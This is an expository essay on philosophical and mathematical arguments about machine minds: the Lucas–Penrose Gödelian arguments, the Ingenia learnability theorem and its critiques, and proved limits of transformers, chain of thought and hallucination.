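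Stronger axioms of other kinds have the same effect. Peano arithmetic, the usual set of axioms for the whole numbers, does not prove its own Gödel sentence, but the standard axioms of set theory do prove it, because they prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. A computer that reasons from set theory can therefore prove the sentence that was supposed to be beyond a machine. Set theory has its own Gödel sentence, and a person, like a machine, must assume something stronger still to prove it.

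Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, doubted that people could keep going past each new system for ever. The labels for these systems (ω, ω + 1 and onwards) are ordinals, which continue the counting past all the whole numbers. Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene had shown that no program can name all the ordinals the opponent might need, so perhaps people would run out of names too. Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a talk he first gave in 1990, replied that this assumes people share the limits of machines, which is the point at issue. He added that the person only needs to go one step past whatever system the opponent has chosen, without naming every ordinal.

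The statistician I. J. Good asked how Lucas knew that he could always take that step. If Lucas could prove it, somebody could use the proof to design a machine that always takes the step too. Lucas conceded that he had no proof. He said he had a "hard negative argument" against each particular machine and a "hand-waving positive argument" that something similar will work against the next one. He thought he could reasonably be confident that he had "got the hang of" a style of argument without being able to write it down as a program. That may be reasonable, but a program that has learned a skill from examples can't write down its rule either. Even the negative argument depends on step 5, that a person can see the truth of G.

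### Turing's answer and the problem of consistency

Alan Turing answered an argument of this kind before Lucas published his. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he called it "the mathematical objection". Suppose someone describes a machine to a computer and asks whether that machine will ever answer "yes" to any question. If the described machine is related in a certain way to the computer being asked, the computer will answer wrongly or not at all. Turing accepted this result, but pointed out that people had only asserted, without proof, that the human intellect has no such limits. He added that people often answer questions wrongly too, and that someone who catches out one machine has not triumphed over all machines, since another may answer correctly.

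Lucas replied that he was trying to show only that minds are different from machines, not that they are better. He argued that if a person is a machine, the person is one particular machine, so it doesn't matter what other machines can do. This answers Turing's last point well but doesn't address the one about proof. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley illustrated the point about proof with a sentence along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everybody except Lucas can see that it is true and say so, but that hardly shows that everybody else has a different kind of mind from Lucas.

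The trouble with step 5 is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that much too. Gödel's code numbers turn the argument into reasoning about whole numbers, so a system F with the usual axioms of arithmetic can go through it line by line. In symbols,

F ⊢ Con(F) → G(F)

where ⊢ means "proves" and Con(F) is the arithmetical sentence that expresses the consistency of F. If F could also prove Con(F), it could put the two together and prove G(F), which no consistent system can do. So a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The person and the machine are level until the person claims to know that the system is consistent.

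Feeling strongly that some axioms are sound is not enough to know that they are. At the end of the nineteenth century, Gottlob Frege derived arithmetic from principles about sets that looked obvious, but Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them. An inconsistent system proves everything, including its own Gödel sentence, which is true only if the system cannot prove it. The Gödel sentence of Frege's system is therefore false. Anyone who had claimed to see that it was true because the axioms were plainly correct would have been wrong.

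Hilary Putnam objected that Lucas's argument makes a logical mistake. Lucas can say "I can see that, if the system is consistent, G is true", where G is the system's Gödel sentence. But his argument needs "if the system is consistent, I can see that G is true", which does not follow. Lucas answered that his opponent must vouch for the machine, and that it is enough to ask whether the machine would prove its own Gödel sentence. If it would, he argued, it is inconsistent and so is not a model of a mind. If it wouldn't, there is at least one sentence it cannot prove, so it is consistent, and the person can conclude that its Gödel sentence is true.

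This is ingenious, but the person has won by being given a piece of information, and a machine given the same information could draw the same conclusion. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, a review of a later version of the argument, David Chalmers (1995) makes the general point that a system can, without contradiction, learn from an outside source that it is consistent, since Gödel's theorem limits only what it can prove unaided. The opponent may also honestly not know whether the system is consistent, because no algorithm can tell in every case. Lucas would send such an opponent away to find out.

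Putnam also suggested to Lucas in conversation that people are machines, but inconsistent ones. Lucas replied that people are "not so much inconsistent as fallible", because they give something up when they notice a contradiction, whereas an inconsistent machine would affirm both halves of it. The logician Hartley Rogers had proposed a machine that behaves more like a person, adopting an unproved conjecture as an axiom and dropping it if it leads to a contradiction. Lucas thought Gödel's method would still apply to such a machine, since it revises its axioms by rule. Yasha Savelyev's *Incompleteness for stably consistent formal systems* (2020) partly supports him. It extends the incompleteness theorems to systems that may retract statements, counting only the statements they eventually keep for good. But these systems also cannot prove that they meet the consistency condition the theorem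 requires, so Lucas would again have to learn it some other way.

### A program nobody can read

Paul Benacerraf concluded instead that perhaps a person is a machine but cannot find out which one. Lucas complained that an opponent who presents a black box and refuses to open it has made no definite claim, and could just as well have hidden a person inside. But the claim that some program matches the mind is definite even if nobody can produce the program.

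Critics also objected that the Gödel sentence of a machine as complicated as a brain would be far too long for anyone to work out. Lucas's answer, which he got from Michael Dummett, was that other mathematicians could help. They could share the writing, but to know that the sentence is true, they would have to establish that the whole system is consistent.

Step 2 makes this look easier than it is. Textbook formal systems have a short list of axioms that a reader can check one at a time. A program that simulated a brain would, as Chalmers puts it, churn away on a statement and eventually output "yes" or "no". A result by the logician William Craig guarantees that some set of axioms and rules gives the same verdicts. But each "rule" might be as complex as the program it came from, and no one could tell whether it is valid by looking at it.

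### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel claimed less than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture he argued that, as the logician Roman Kossak puts it, either no algorithm captures the human mathematical mind or there are "absolutely undecidable problems", meaning statements that people can neither prove nor disprove by any means. Peter Koellner, in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, states the first possibility more precisely as the claim that the mathematical output of an idealised human mind differs from that of every idealised finite machine.

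Suppose a mathematician with unlimited time and paper proves only truths, and some machine produces exactly the statements this mathematician can prove. The machine is consistent, so it has a true Gödel sentence that it cannot produce. The mathematician cannot prove the sentence either, since the two have the same output, and cannot disprove it, since it is true. So either no such machine exists or there is a problem the mathematician can never solve. Matiyasevich's work on Hilbert's tenth problem implies that this problem could be whether a particular polynomial equation has a whole-number solution.

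Gödel's disjunction does not require anyone to know that the machine is consistent, so it avoids the objections to Lucas. Someone who believes the mind is a machine can accept the disjunction and choose the second half. This is not absurd, since nothing guarantees that people can settle every question about whole numbers. Gödel himself preferred the first half but did not think his theorem alone proved it. *Gödel’s incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) summarizes a long study by Stanisław Krajewski, who concluded that the arguments for the first half fail.

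### Penrose's two arguments

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose tried to rule out the second half. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), he revived Lucas's argument but applied it to the methods that mathematicians share and could in principle all come to accept, so that no individual has to know a private program. He also argued that people could recognise their own algorithm as sound. In his view, mathematicians accept a proof because each step comes down to something obvious, not because they follow obscure rules they cannot understand. If an algorithm lay behind their judgement, they would therefore be able to see that it was valid.

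But a mathematician can check every line of a proof without understanding the brain process that found it. Penrose later stated his conclusion more carefully, saying that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true. Chalmers agrees with that claim but sees no threat to AI in it, because mathematicians might still be using a sound algorithm that they cannot know to be sound.

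Penrose thought such an algorithm very unlikely. It would have to handle mathematics well beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and nothing in the lives of our remote ancestors could have selected for that. He proposed that evolution had instead favoured a general capacity for understanding, one that is not a computation and depends on physics nobody has yet worked out. His evolutionary argument counts against a special-purpose program for advanced mathematics, but much less against a general-purpose learning program, which could have been useful for hunting and later for set theory.

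*Shadows of the Mind* (1994) contains a new argument, which is much harder to answer because it does not require anyone to inspect the algorithm. Penrose (1996) states it roughly as follows, using "I am F" as shorthand for "the system F contains every method of proof available to humans".

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. I trust my methods of proof, so on this supposition F is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. Let F′ be F with "I am F" added as an axiom. On the same supposition, F′ is sound too.
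3. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just derived that sentence from the supposition that I am F, and anything I can derive from it F′ ought to be able to prove.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same goes for any other formal system.

Chalmers blames a different premise for the contradiction. He shows that any reasoner, computer or not, that is unshakeably certain of its own consistency will contradict itself if it can do arithmetic, reasons logically, and knows what it believes. Gödel's method yields a sentence S that is true exactly when the reasoner does not believe S. If the reasoner believed S, it would believe both that it believes S and that it does not. The reasoner can work this out, and because it is certain that its beliefs are consistent, it concludes that it does not believe S. That conclusion is equivalent to S, so the reasoner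 now believes S and has contradicted itself. Chalmers concludes that people may well be sound but cannot know it with the certainty that Penrose needs.

Penrose replied that a reasoner can safely trust itself if it limits that trust to certain statements. His argument concerns only statements that a particular computation never stops, and a Gödel sentence is equivalent to one of these. He describes an imaginary reasoner that asserts such a statement exactly when it is true. It can privately reflect that it is always right without contradiction, because Chalmers's sentence S is not of the permitted kind. This reasoner is not a computer, and Penrose concludes that the contradiction in the case of computers comes from assuming that the reasoner is computable.

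The logician Solomon Feferman reviewed the book in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995) and found technical errors. For instance, Penrose had confused two different sentences about a system's consistency. Penrose accepted the corrections but maintained that they left his reasoning intact. Other logicians examined the new argument formally. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), Koellner found that it needs notions of truth and provability that apply without restriction, even to sentences about truth and provability themselves. He built a natural system for such notions, called DTK, in which Gödel's disjunction is provable but Penrose's argument for the first half fails. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* goes further and proves that no consistent theory can express the argument in a straightforward way. Penrose's overall strategy works in a modified theory,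 but only by relying on what the paper calls a "pathological feature".

Penrose also replied to the objection that mathematicians make mistakes. He wrote that mistakes can be corrected, and that he was concerned with the ideal mathematicians aim at. He also argued that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, all of science would fall with it, but this is too strong. Russell's contradiction destroyed Frege's system without affecting the mathematics used to build bridges. People could be reliable throughout ordinary mathematics and still go wrong in the one case Penrose's argument depends on, when they reason about the soundness of their own reasoning.

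### Savelyev's prisoner

Savelyev (2018), in *Non-computability of Human Intelligence*, tried to reach a similar conclusion without Gödel's theorem. He imagines a man alone in a room with a computer. An experimenter gives the man a program and tells him it computes whatever answer he and his computer will jointly give. If he can print a whole number that proves the experimenter wrong, he goes free.

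If he runs the program on his own situation and waits for the predicted number so that he can print that number plus one, the program may never finish, because it has to imitate him waiting for a computer, which is running a program that imitates him waiting for a computer, and so on. Savelyev avoids this by having the prisoner run only the part of the program that covers what he would do if no prediction arrived. If that part finishes within, say, one second, he adds one to the result and prints it. If it doesn't, he prints any number at once, and the program is wrong about his timing. If the computer runs ten billion times as fast as a simulation that keeps pace with his thinking, he could even take up to a century to print the number and still prove her wrong.

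Savelyev proves that a "sane" prisoner cannot be both computable and sound. A sane prisoner contradicts any prediction he knows about and asserts that his own judgements about the program are sound. The theorem also applies to a robot in the prisoner's place, so a sane robot will misjudge its own program. The theorem therefore separates people from robots only if people would judge soundly in the same position. Savelyev defends that assumption by appealing to conscious experience and to the fact that people trust mathematics with their lives, and Penrose's argument depends on much the same confidence in human judgement.

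### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) make this assumption of confidence an explicit condition. They prove that no AI system can have three strictly defined properties at once, but they do not claim that people surpass every possible AI.

- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer. It may say "don't know" as often as it likes.
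- A group of people *trusts* a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

The main example is checking whether a program always stops. Suppose for simplicity that the AI system, A, always finishes and makes no random choices. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program, Gödel_program, that works like Contrary in the halting problem proof. It runs A to check whether Gödel_program itself always stops, then loops for ever if A outputs "yes" and stops immediately otherwise.

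As before, "yes" would be wrong, so an accurate A gives some other answer, and the program stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove in these few lines that Gödel_program stops. A can't answer "yes", so it lacks human-level reasoning.

The full proof also covers systems that make random choices or sometimes run forever. In that version, Gödel_program does not call A. It takes another program P and a record of what A did when examining P. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that P always stops, Gödel_program runs P on this same pair of inputs and puts "Not" in front of the result. Otherwise it stops. Suppose a genuine record showed an accurate A approving Gödel_program. Given its own text and that record, Gödel_program would have to output "Not" followed by its own output, which is impossible.

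The result also holds when running time is finite. For any time limit T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that does not stop within T steps and give a short proof of this for people who trust A. An accurate A must answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost T steps itself. If T is a trillion, a person who trusts A can settle in a paragraph what A could settle only after nearly a trillion steps. The same construction gives problems about planning and finding a route through a network. Panigrahy and Sharan stress that these are worst cases, and that a system could fail on them and still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

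The argument depends largely on the word "trusted", which here means assumed outright to be accurate. Suppose engineers test a program checker on ten million programs, find no errors, and decide to assume that it is accurate. They can now prove that Gödel_program stops, but the proof uses their assumption as a premise. Without that assumption, they have shown only that *if* the checker is accurate, the program stops, and the checker may be able to prove this too. If the engineers add the assumption to the checker, they have a new checker with its own Gödel_program. Their assumption may also be false. If the checker wrongly approves Gödel_program, the program will loop forever, and the engineers will have reached a false conclusion.

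If the engineers think only that the checker is very probably accurate, they have good reason to expect the program to stop but cannot prove it, so the checker's "don't know" does not count against it under the definition of human-level reasoning. Loosening the accuracy standard instead does not remove the limit. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that answer with probabilities, which need only be within 0.25 of the true ones. For any such system that always finishes, there is a program that stops with probability at least 0.99 and on which the system always abstains. People who assume outright that the system meets this looser standard can prove that the program will almost certainly stop.

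## Whether a human-like mind can be learned from examples

Benacerraf suggested that a person might be a machine and be unable to find out which one. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about machine learning in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. Unlike Lucas and Penrose, they accept that thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that some program behaves as people do. They claim to prove that engineers cannot find such a program by training on examples of human behaviour, because the search is intractable. The claimed proof assumes perfect examples from a distribution that never changes, so it does not rely on Landgrebe and Smith's objection that the world keeps departing from its past.

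### Dr. Ingenia's problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Ingenia draws examples from a distribution *D*. Each example pairs a situation *s* with something a person did in it, and contains no errors or irrelevant detail.

Both halves of an example are strings of bits. A situation has *n* bits, so *n* measures how complicated situations can be. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the smaller set of behaviours that people might show in situation *s*. Ingenia also has a size limit, *K*, which stands for the computer memory available to store the finished program. The problem, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program *A* of length at most *K* such that

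Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*), with *s* drawn from *D*

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. On the right, |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| is the probability that a behaviour chosen at random would be human-like, and ε(*n*) is the margin by which the program must beat it. The margin only has to be "non-negligible", which means it stays above 1/*n*ᵈ for large *n* and some fixed *d*. The training method may also fail most of the time, as long as it succeeds with some non-negligible probability δ(*n*).

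The standard is very low. Suppose there are eight possible behaviours, two of them human-like, and each situation is described in 100 bits. Choosing at random gives a human-like behaviour 25% of the time. If *d* is 2, a program only has to do so 25.01% of the time, and the training method only has to produce such a program once in 10,000 attempts.

Van Rooij and colleagues also allow that the finished program could run quickly. Their result would still hold if people think by fast computations, because it concerns the work of finding the program.

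### The Ingenia theorem

The "Ingenia theorem" is the result that AI-by-Learning is intractable. Its proof starts from a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, which has nothing to do with human behaviour. The puzzle supplies a source of pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* bits and *y* is a single bit, and a size limit *k*. It comes with a promise that one of two things is true:

- Some fast program of length at most *k* always gets *y* right when given *x*.
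- No program of length at most *k*, however slow, gets *y* right with probability above ½ + 1/2^(*n*^(1−*c*)), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1.

With *n* = 1,000 and *c* = 0.1, the excess over one half in the second case is less than 1 in 10¹⁵⁰. The puzzle is to tell which case holds. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that this is NP-hard, even though the first case offers perfection and the second essentially nothing better than a coin toss. Van Rooij and colleagues then show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would solve the puzzle.

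1. Suppose that M is a fast training method that solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any instance of the puzzle. Treat each *x* as a situation and *y* as the one human-like behaviour out of two, and set *K* equal to *k*. Blind choice now scores one half.
3. Run M many times on fresh examples. Each run yields a program.
4. Test every program on new examples and keep the one with the best score.
5. If a short perfect program exists, M has a fair chance on each run of finding something noticeably better than a coin toss. With a chance of 1 in 1,000 per run, for instance, 10,000 runs would all fail less than once in 20,000 tries.
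6. If no short program beats a coin toss, M cannot find one, and the best score stays close to one half.
7. So the best score reveals, with high probability, which case holds.

Every step is fast if M is, so M would give a fast randomised algorithm for an NP-hard problem. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, M does not exist either.

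### Decoys and tide tables

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that anyone who calls human-level AI inevitable must have a feasible procedure that is bound to find it, and that the theorem rules out such a procedure. They call it "astronomically unlikely" that anyone will build anything like a human mind in the next few decades. They consider existing systems "decoys" that look human in casual use but fail under careful testing. They also argue that building the mind in pieces would not help. Abilities such as language and reasoning are open-ended enough for the theorem to apply to them, and if engineers could both make the pieces and join them quickly, they would have a fast method for building the whole, which the theorem rules out.

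They even say that today's systems miss the low standard in the formula, which is hard to believe. There are about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 characters made of letters and spaces, and almost none of them is an acceptable reply to a given question, so choosing at random scores practically zero. A chatbot that gave acceptable replies to one question in a hundred would beat that by about a percentage point. Strictly, the standard concerns what happens as *n* grows, so no single system can meet it or miss it. They also write that AI will remain "wrong in exponentially many situations", which is compatible with being right nearly always. If each situation is described by 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible situations, and a program that erred in one in a billion would still be wrong in about 10²¹ of them.

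They also criticise an approach to psychology they call "makeism", the belief that building a mind is enough to explain it, or even the only way to explain it. They object that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. A computer can sort a list by many different algorithms, and you can't tell from the sorted list which one it used. Radboud University, where van Rooij and Guest work, reports a comparison with tide tables, which predicted high and low water long before anyone knew what caused the tides. This objection doesn't depend on the Ingenia theorem, because even if engineers did train a perfect imitation of a person, psychologists would still have to find out whether it worked as people do.

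### Guerzhoy's objections

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy thinks the theorem is not about human behaviour. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that the proof would still work if "human-like AI" were replaced throughout with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a well-known collection of labelled photographs. Yet neural networks learned to classify those photographs in 2012. A similar substitution would "prove" that no machine can learn the trivial task of telling dark images from bright ones.

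He traces the trouble to *D*, which van Rooij and colleagues introduce as the distribution of what people do in various situations. But in the proof, M has to work for whatever distribution the puzzle supplies. A training method could do well on human behaviour and poorly on Hirahara's puzzles, and step 5 above would then fail. The proof does work if AI-by-Learning means learning from *any* distribution, but it then shows only that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s.

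The one restriction van Rooij and colleagues place on *D* is that a fast program must be able to generate examples from it. Guerzhoy replies that this excludes very little, because a fast program can generate endless gibberish that no person would write. Human behaviour is far more structured. For example, anyone predicting a chess player's next move can rule out illegal moves.

This is the difference between a worst-case result and a result about a particular case. Finding values that make a logical formula true is NP-hard in general, but it is easy when the formula is a list of conditions with at most two variables each. A formula is therefore not necessarily hard just because it belongs to a family with hard members. The idealisations in Ingenia's favour do not solve this problem. Van Rooij and colleagues say that assuming perfect data gives them a lower bound on the difficulty of the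 real task. Guerzhoy answers that they made the task easier in some ways but possibly much harder in another, by requiring success on every distribution.

If thinking is computation, a child's brain is also a learning method, and it produces human-like conversation after some years of examples. The theorem is consistent with this because a child has to cope only with the examples that human life provides. Evolution may have prepared children's brains for the job, while engineers start with much less, but the theorem does not establish how much preparation is needed.

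A repaired proof would need an exact definition of "human-like". The formula uses the set *B*ₛ without specifying what belongs to it, and Guerzhoy argues that nobody can mathematically translate a hard puzzle into a problem about human behaviour without first defining human behaviour mathematically.

Guerzhoy considers one way round this. People can follow almost any algorithm with pencil and paper, so perhaps the record of human behaviour does contain unlearnable patterns, such as the results of scrambling a message with a cryptographic function. He doubts it for two reasons. First, people can do little of this in their heads. If the examples include what they wrote on the paper, the pattern may become much easier to learn. If the examples leave the paper out, the task may become unfair, since nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, and that is hardly a defect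 in a mind. Second, people mostly follow known algorithms, and the training data may already contain programs for these. Even if part of human behaviour were unlearnable, the theorem's conclusion would not follow, because a program could fail completely on that part and still beat chance overall.

His last objection concerns inductive bias, a learning system's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, the kind that succeeded on ImageNet, apply the same small filters to every part of an image, so what they learn about an edge in one corner carries over to the others. This bias suits photographs but would be useless for random dots. A well-chosen bias makes learning quick in cases where a search without one might be hopeless. Guerzhoy allows that engineers may never discover the right biases for human-level AI, but nobody has proved that they can't.

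He does not claim to have shown that human-level AI is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable. But his objection to their proof seems decisive. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the theorem, published his critique in 2026.

A later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), adds a more speculative point. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that talk. If producing such creatures is an intractable problem, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy thinks it would be more reasonable to doubt that P differs from NP. But "intractable" describes how the required computation grows with ever larger inputs, and the evolution of one species is a single case. Evolution also had a few billion years and did not work from samples of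 human behaviour. Its history shows that a physical process can produce a human mind, but not how quickly engineers could do so.

### The size limit

The Ingenia theorem also depends on the limit *K* more than the paper suggests. The paper treats *K* as a memory limit and remarks that an engineer who runs out can buy more. In Hirahara's hard cases, buying more memory would solve the problem.

The rules in those cases are simple: each outputs 1 if an odd number of certain positions in the string *x* contain a 1. Every example gives an equation about which positions matter, and a computer can quickly find a rule that fits by solving the equations together. Writing down a rule for strings of 1,000 bits takes about 1,000 bits, one for each position. A much shorter program exists only if the chosen positions follow some pattern, such as every third one. Hirahara proved that it is NP-hard to tell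 whether any rule that fits has such a short program. An engineer who wants good predictions and has room for the longer rule does not need to know whether a shorter program exists.

For each larger *K* there are bigger puzzles that are hard again, so the theorem still holds as a statement about all sizes. But it would be more relevant to real training if learning remained NP-hard when the program could be much longer than the shortest one that works. Researchers suspect that it does, but an unconditional proof is currently out of reach, according to Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026) in *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions*. They prove a version of this claim from two further unproved assumptions, one about cryptography and one about the lengths of proofs in logic.

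Encryption provides older evidence that some patterns cannot be learned quickly, whatever the size of the learner's programs. The output of a good cipher looks random to anyone without the key, so a learner that could predict it from examples would have broken the cipher. If secure ciphers exist, some functions are quick to compute but infeasible to learn. The size limit is therefore a lesser problem for van Rooij and colleagues' argument than the lack of any link between such functions and human behaviour.

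### No free lunch

According to the no-free-lunch theorem, no learning method beats another on average when all problems are equally likely, which is why a learner needs some bias. For example, a forecaster might know Monday's and Tuesday's weather and have to guess Wednesday's. Each day is either dry (D) or rainy (R), so there are eight possible sequences for the three days. One method predicts the same weather as Tuesday's, and another predicts the opposite.

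| Monday, Tuesday | Wednesday | "Same as Tuesday" | "Opposite of Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, D | D | right | wrong |
| D, D | R | wrong | right |
| D, R | D | wrong | right |
| D, R | R | right | wrong |
| R, D | D | right | wrong |
| R, D | R | wrong | right |
| R, R | D | wrong | right |
| R, R | R | right | wrong |

Each method is right in four of the eight possibilities. No method can do better, because for any weather on Monday and Tuesday, Wednesday is dry in one possibility and wet in another, so any guess is right in one and wrong in the other.

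If the weather never changes more than once in three days, D, R, D and R, D, R are impossible, which leaves six possibilities. "Same as Tuesday" is right in four of them and "opposite of Tuesday" in two, so this modest regularity makes the first method better than the second.

The table applies equally to people and computers. If all eight possibilities were equally likely, experienced meteorologists would also be right half the time. Brcic and Yampolskiy describe the theorem as a formal version of a riddle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald anyone has examined fits the rule "emeralds are green", but also the rule "emeralds are green until some future date and blue afterwards", and the observations alone give no reason to prefer either rule. People prefer the first and predict well with it. Since people do learn from experience, the world they live in must have regularities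 that suit their biases, and a machine with suitable biases can use the same regularities.

### Undecidable learnability

In 2019 Shai Ben-David and colleagues described a learning problem for which the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor disprove that a successful learner exists. The question is undecidable in Gödel's sense because it involves infinite sets whose relative sizes those axioms leave open. Digital computers handle finite strings of bits, so their training doesn't raise that question. Brcic and Yampolskiy also mention a problem that is undecidable in Turing's sense. No algorithm can tell, for every learning algorithm, whether it will always fit a dataset too loosely, even with unlimited training time. Engineers can still train a particular system and measure how well it fits the data.

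### What a theorem about real training would need

A proof that training cannot produce a human-like mind would have to identify a mathematical property of human behaviour and show that this property makes the behaviour hard to learn. The hard cases would also have to be common in ordinary life, since a system that failed only on rare cases could still match people in most of what they do.

The estimate of decades or longer also does not follow from the Ingenia theorem, because the theorem gives no figure for situations as complicated as the ones people face. A number of steps that grows faster than every polynomial can still be small at the sizes that matter. For example, a method that takes 1.001ⁿ steps is intractable by the usual definition, but for *n* = 10,000 it takes about 22,000 steps, while a "tractable" method with *n*³ steps takes a trillion.

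What can be learned also depends on the amount and kind of data. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, use NP-hardness to show that for some learning problems a fast method must use more examples than a slow one. More data can therefore sometimes make up for a shortage of computing time. A proof about learning only from finished behaviour would not cover a system that also trains on people's written working or is told which of its answers were wrong.

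Encryption comes closest to meeting these demands. Cryptographers specify the function exactly, choose the key at random so that typical cases are hard, and estimate how much computation an attack would take for the key lengths in use. They therefore have good reason to expect that no practical amount of training will teach a network to predict the output of a sound cipher, but no one has a comparable description of human conversation.

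## Limits proved for language models

The Ingenia theorem covers learning in general, including patterns that no person would produce. Other researchers have proved theorems specifically about the transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current chatbots.

A transformer turns each token of the text so far, a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each list, and a small network transforms the result. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the stack again. Each run is called a forward pass. The amount of computation in a forward pass depends on the size of the model and the length of the text, but not on how hard the question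 is. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, counted the operations that a small Llama model performs on a prompt of 17 tokens. The count was always 109,243,372,873, whether the prompt asked about renewable energy or posed a number puzzle.

### What one forward pass can compute

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out what the fixed stack of layers implies by comparing transformers with circuits of simple gates, each of which takes in some bits and outputs one. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from an input to the output, so it measures how many steps must happen one after another. TC0 is the class of problems that such circuits can solve when their depth stays the same for every input length and the number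 of gates grows only polynomially with that length.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer answering in a single pass can solve only problems in TC0. They assume that the number of digits used for each value inside the network grows only logarithmically with the input's length. A circuit of fixed depth can then do the arithmetic of one layer, and since the number of layers is fixed, a circuit of fixed depth can do the arithmetic of the whole network. TC0 includes multiplying long numbers and sorting a list, but it seems to exclude problems that require a long chain of dependent steps.

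In a shell game with five cups, the task is to work out where a ball ends up after a list of swaps, each between two cups. The obvious method takes one step per swap. A faster one combines neighbouring swaps in pairs, all at the same time, so that 1,000 swaps become 500 rearrangements, then 250, and after ten rounds a single one. But a million swaps still take 20 rounds, and a TC0 circuit must have the same depth for every length. David Barrington's work in the 1980s implies that a fixed-depth method for five cups would yield one for every problem in the class NC1, where the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Most complexity theorists believe that no such method exists, though nobody had proved it when Merrill and Sabharwal wrote. Fixed depth is enough for four cups or fewer.

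This bound limits real models less than it seems to. An 80-layer network that needed four layers per round could do 20 rounds, enough for a million swaps, although training might not find that method. The bound is more serious for problems with no known shortcut, such as computing the output of a large circuit in which each logic gate depends on earlier ones.

### Written steps, tools and memory

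A model can get around the fixed depth by writing out intermediate steps. If it writes down the ball's position after each swap, each new line depends only on the previous line and the next instruction, which one pass can handle. Each token it writes becomes input to another pass, so writing 1,000 lines gives it at least 1,000 passes in sequence. This text is called a chain of thought, and "reasoning models" write a lot of it before they answer.

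Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) how much more a transformer can compute when it writes out intermediate steps before answering. Here *n* is the length of the input.

| Written steps | Yes-or-no problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log *n* | Slightly more, but nothing that needs more than a logarithmic amount of memory |
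| About *n* | Every problem that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can solve, including the five cups |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

A transformer that writes out enough working can therefore solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The results in the last two rows assume a slight change to the standard transformer, and they show only that suitable values for the network's weights exist, not that training will find them. The model's context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once, must also be long enough to hold all its working.

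External memory removes that last restriction. Dale Schuurmans showed in 2023 that an existing Google language model, with no further training, could simulate a universal Turing machine if a simple program stored its outputs and fed them back when needed. The model only had to apply each of the machine's rules correctly. Tools such as a program interpreter have a similar effect, because the model can write a program and have the interpreter run the long chain of steps.

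### A wrong answer for every model

A language model "hallucinates" when it produces a plausible falsehood, such as an invented journal article. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) claims to prove that no choice of architecture, training data or prompt can eliminate hallucination. The paper defines hallucination in a "formal world" where every input has exactly one correct output, given by a computable function *f*. A model hallucinates in that world if, at every stage of its training, it gives the wrong output for at least one input.

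Their proof uses the diagonal method familiar from the halting problem. List all the models, at all their stages of training, in one sequence and all possible questions in another. Write each model's answers in a row. Then define the correct answer to each question so that it differs from the answer on the diagonal, for instance by adding one:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
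| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 2 | **7** | 5 |
| Model 2 | 4 | 3 | **9** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 8 | 10 |

Model 0 is wrong about question 0, model 1 about question 1, and so on through the infinite list. Xu and colleagues then strengthen the construction by making the correct answer to question n differ from the answers of all the models from 0 through n, so every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

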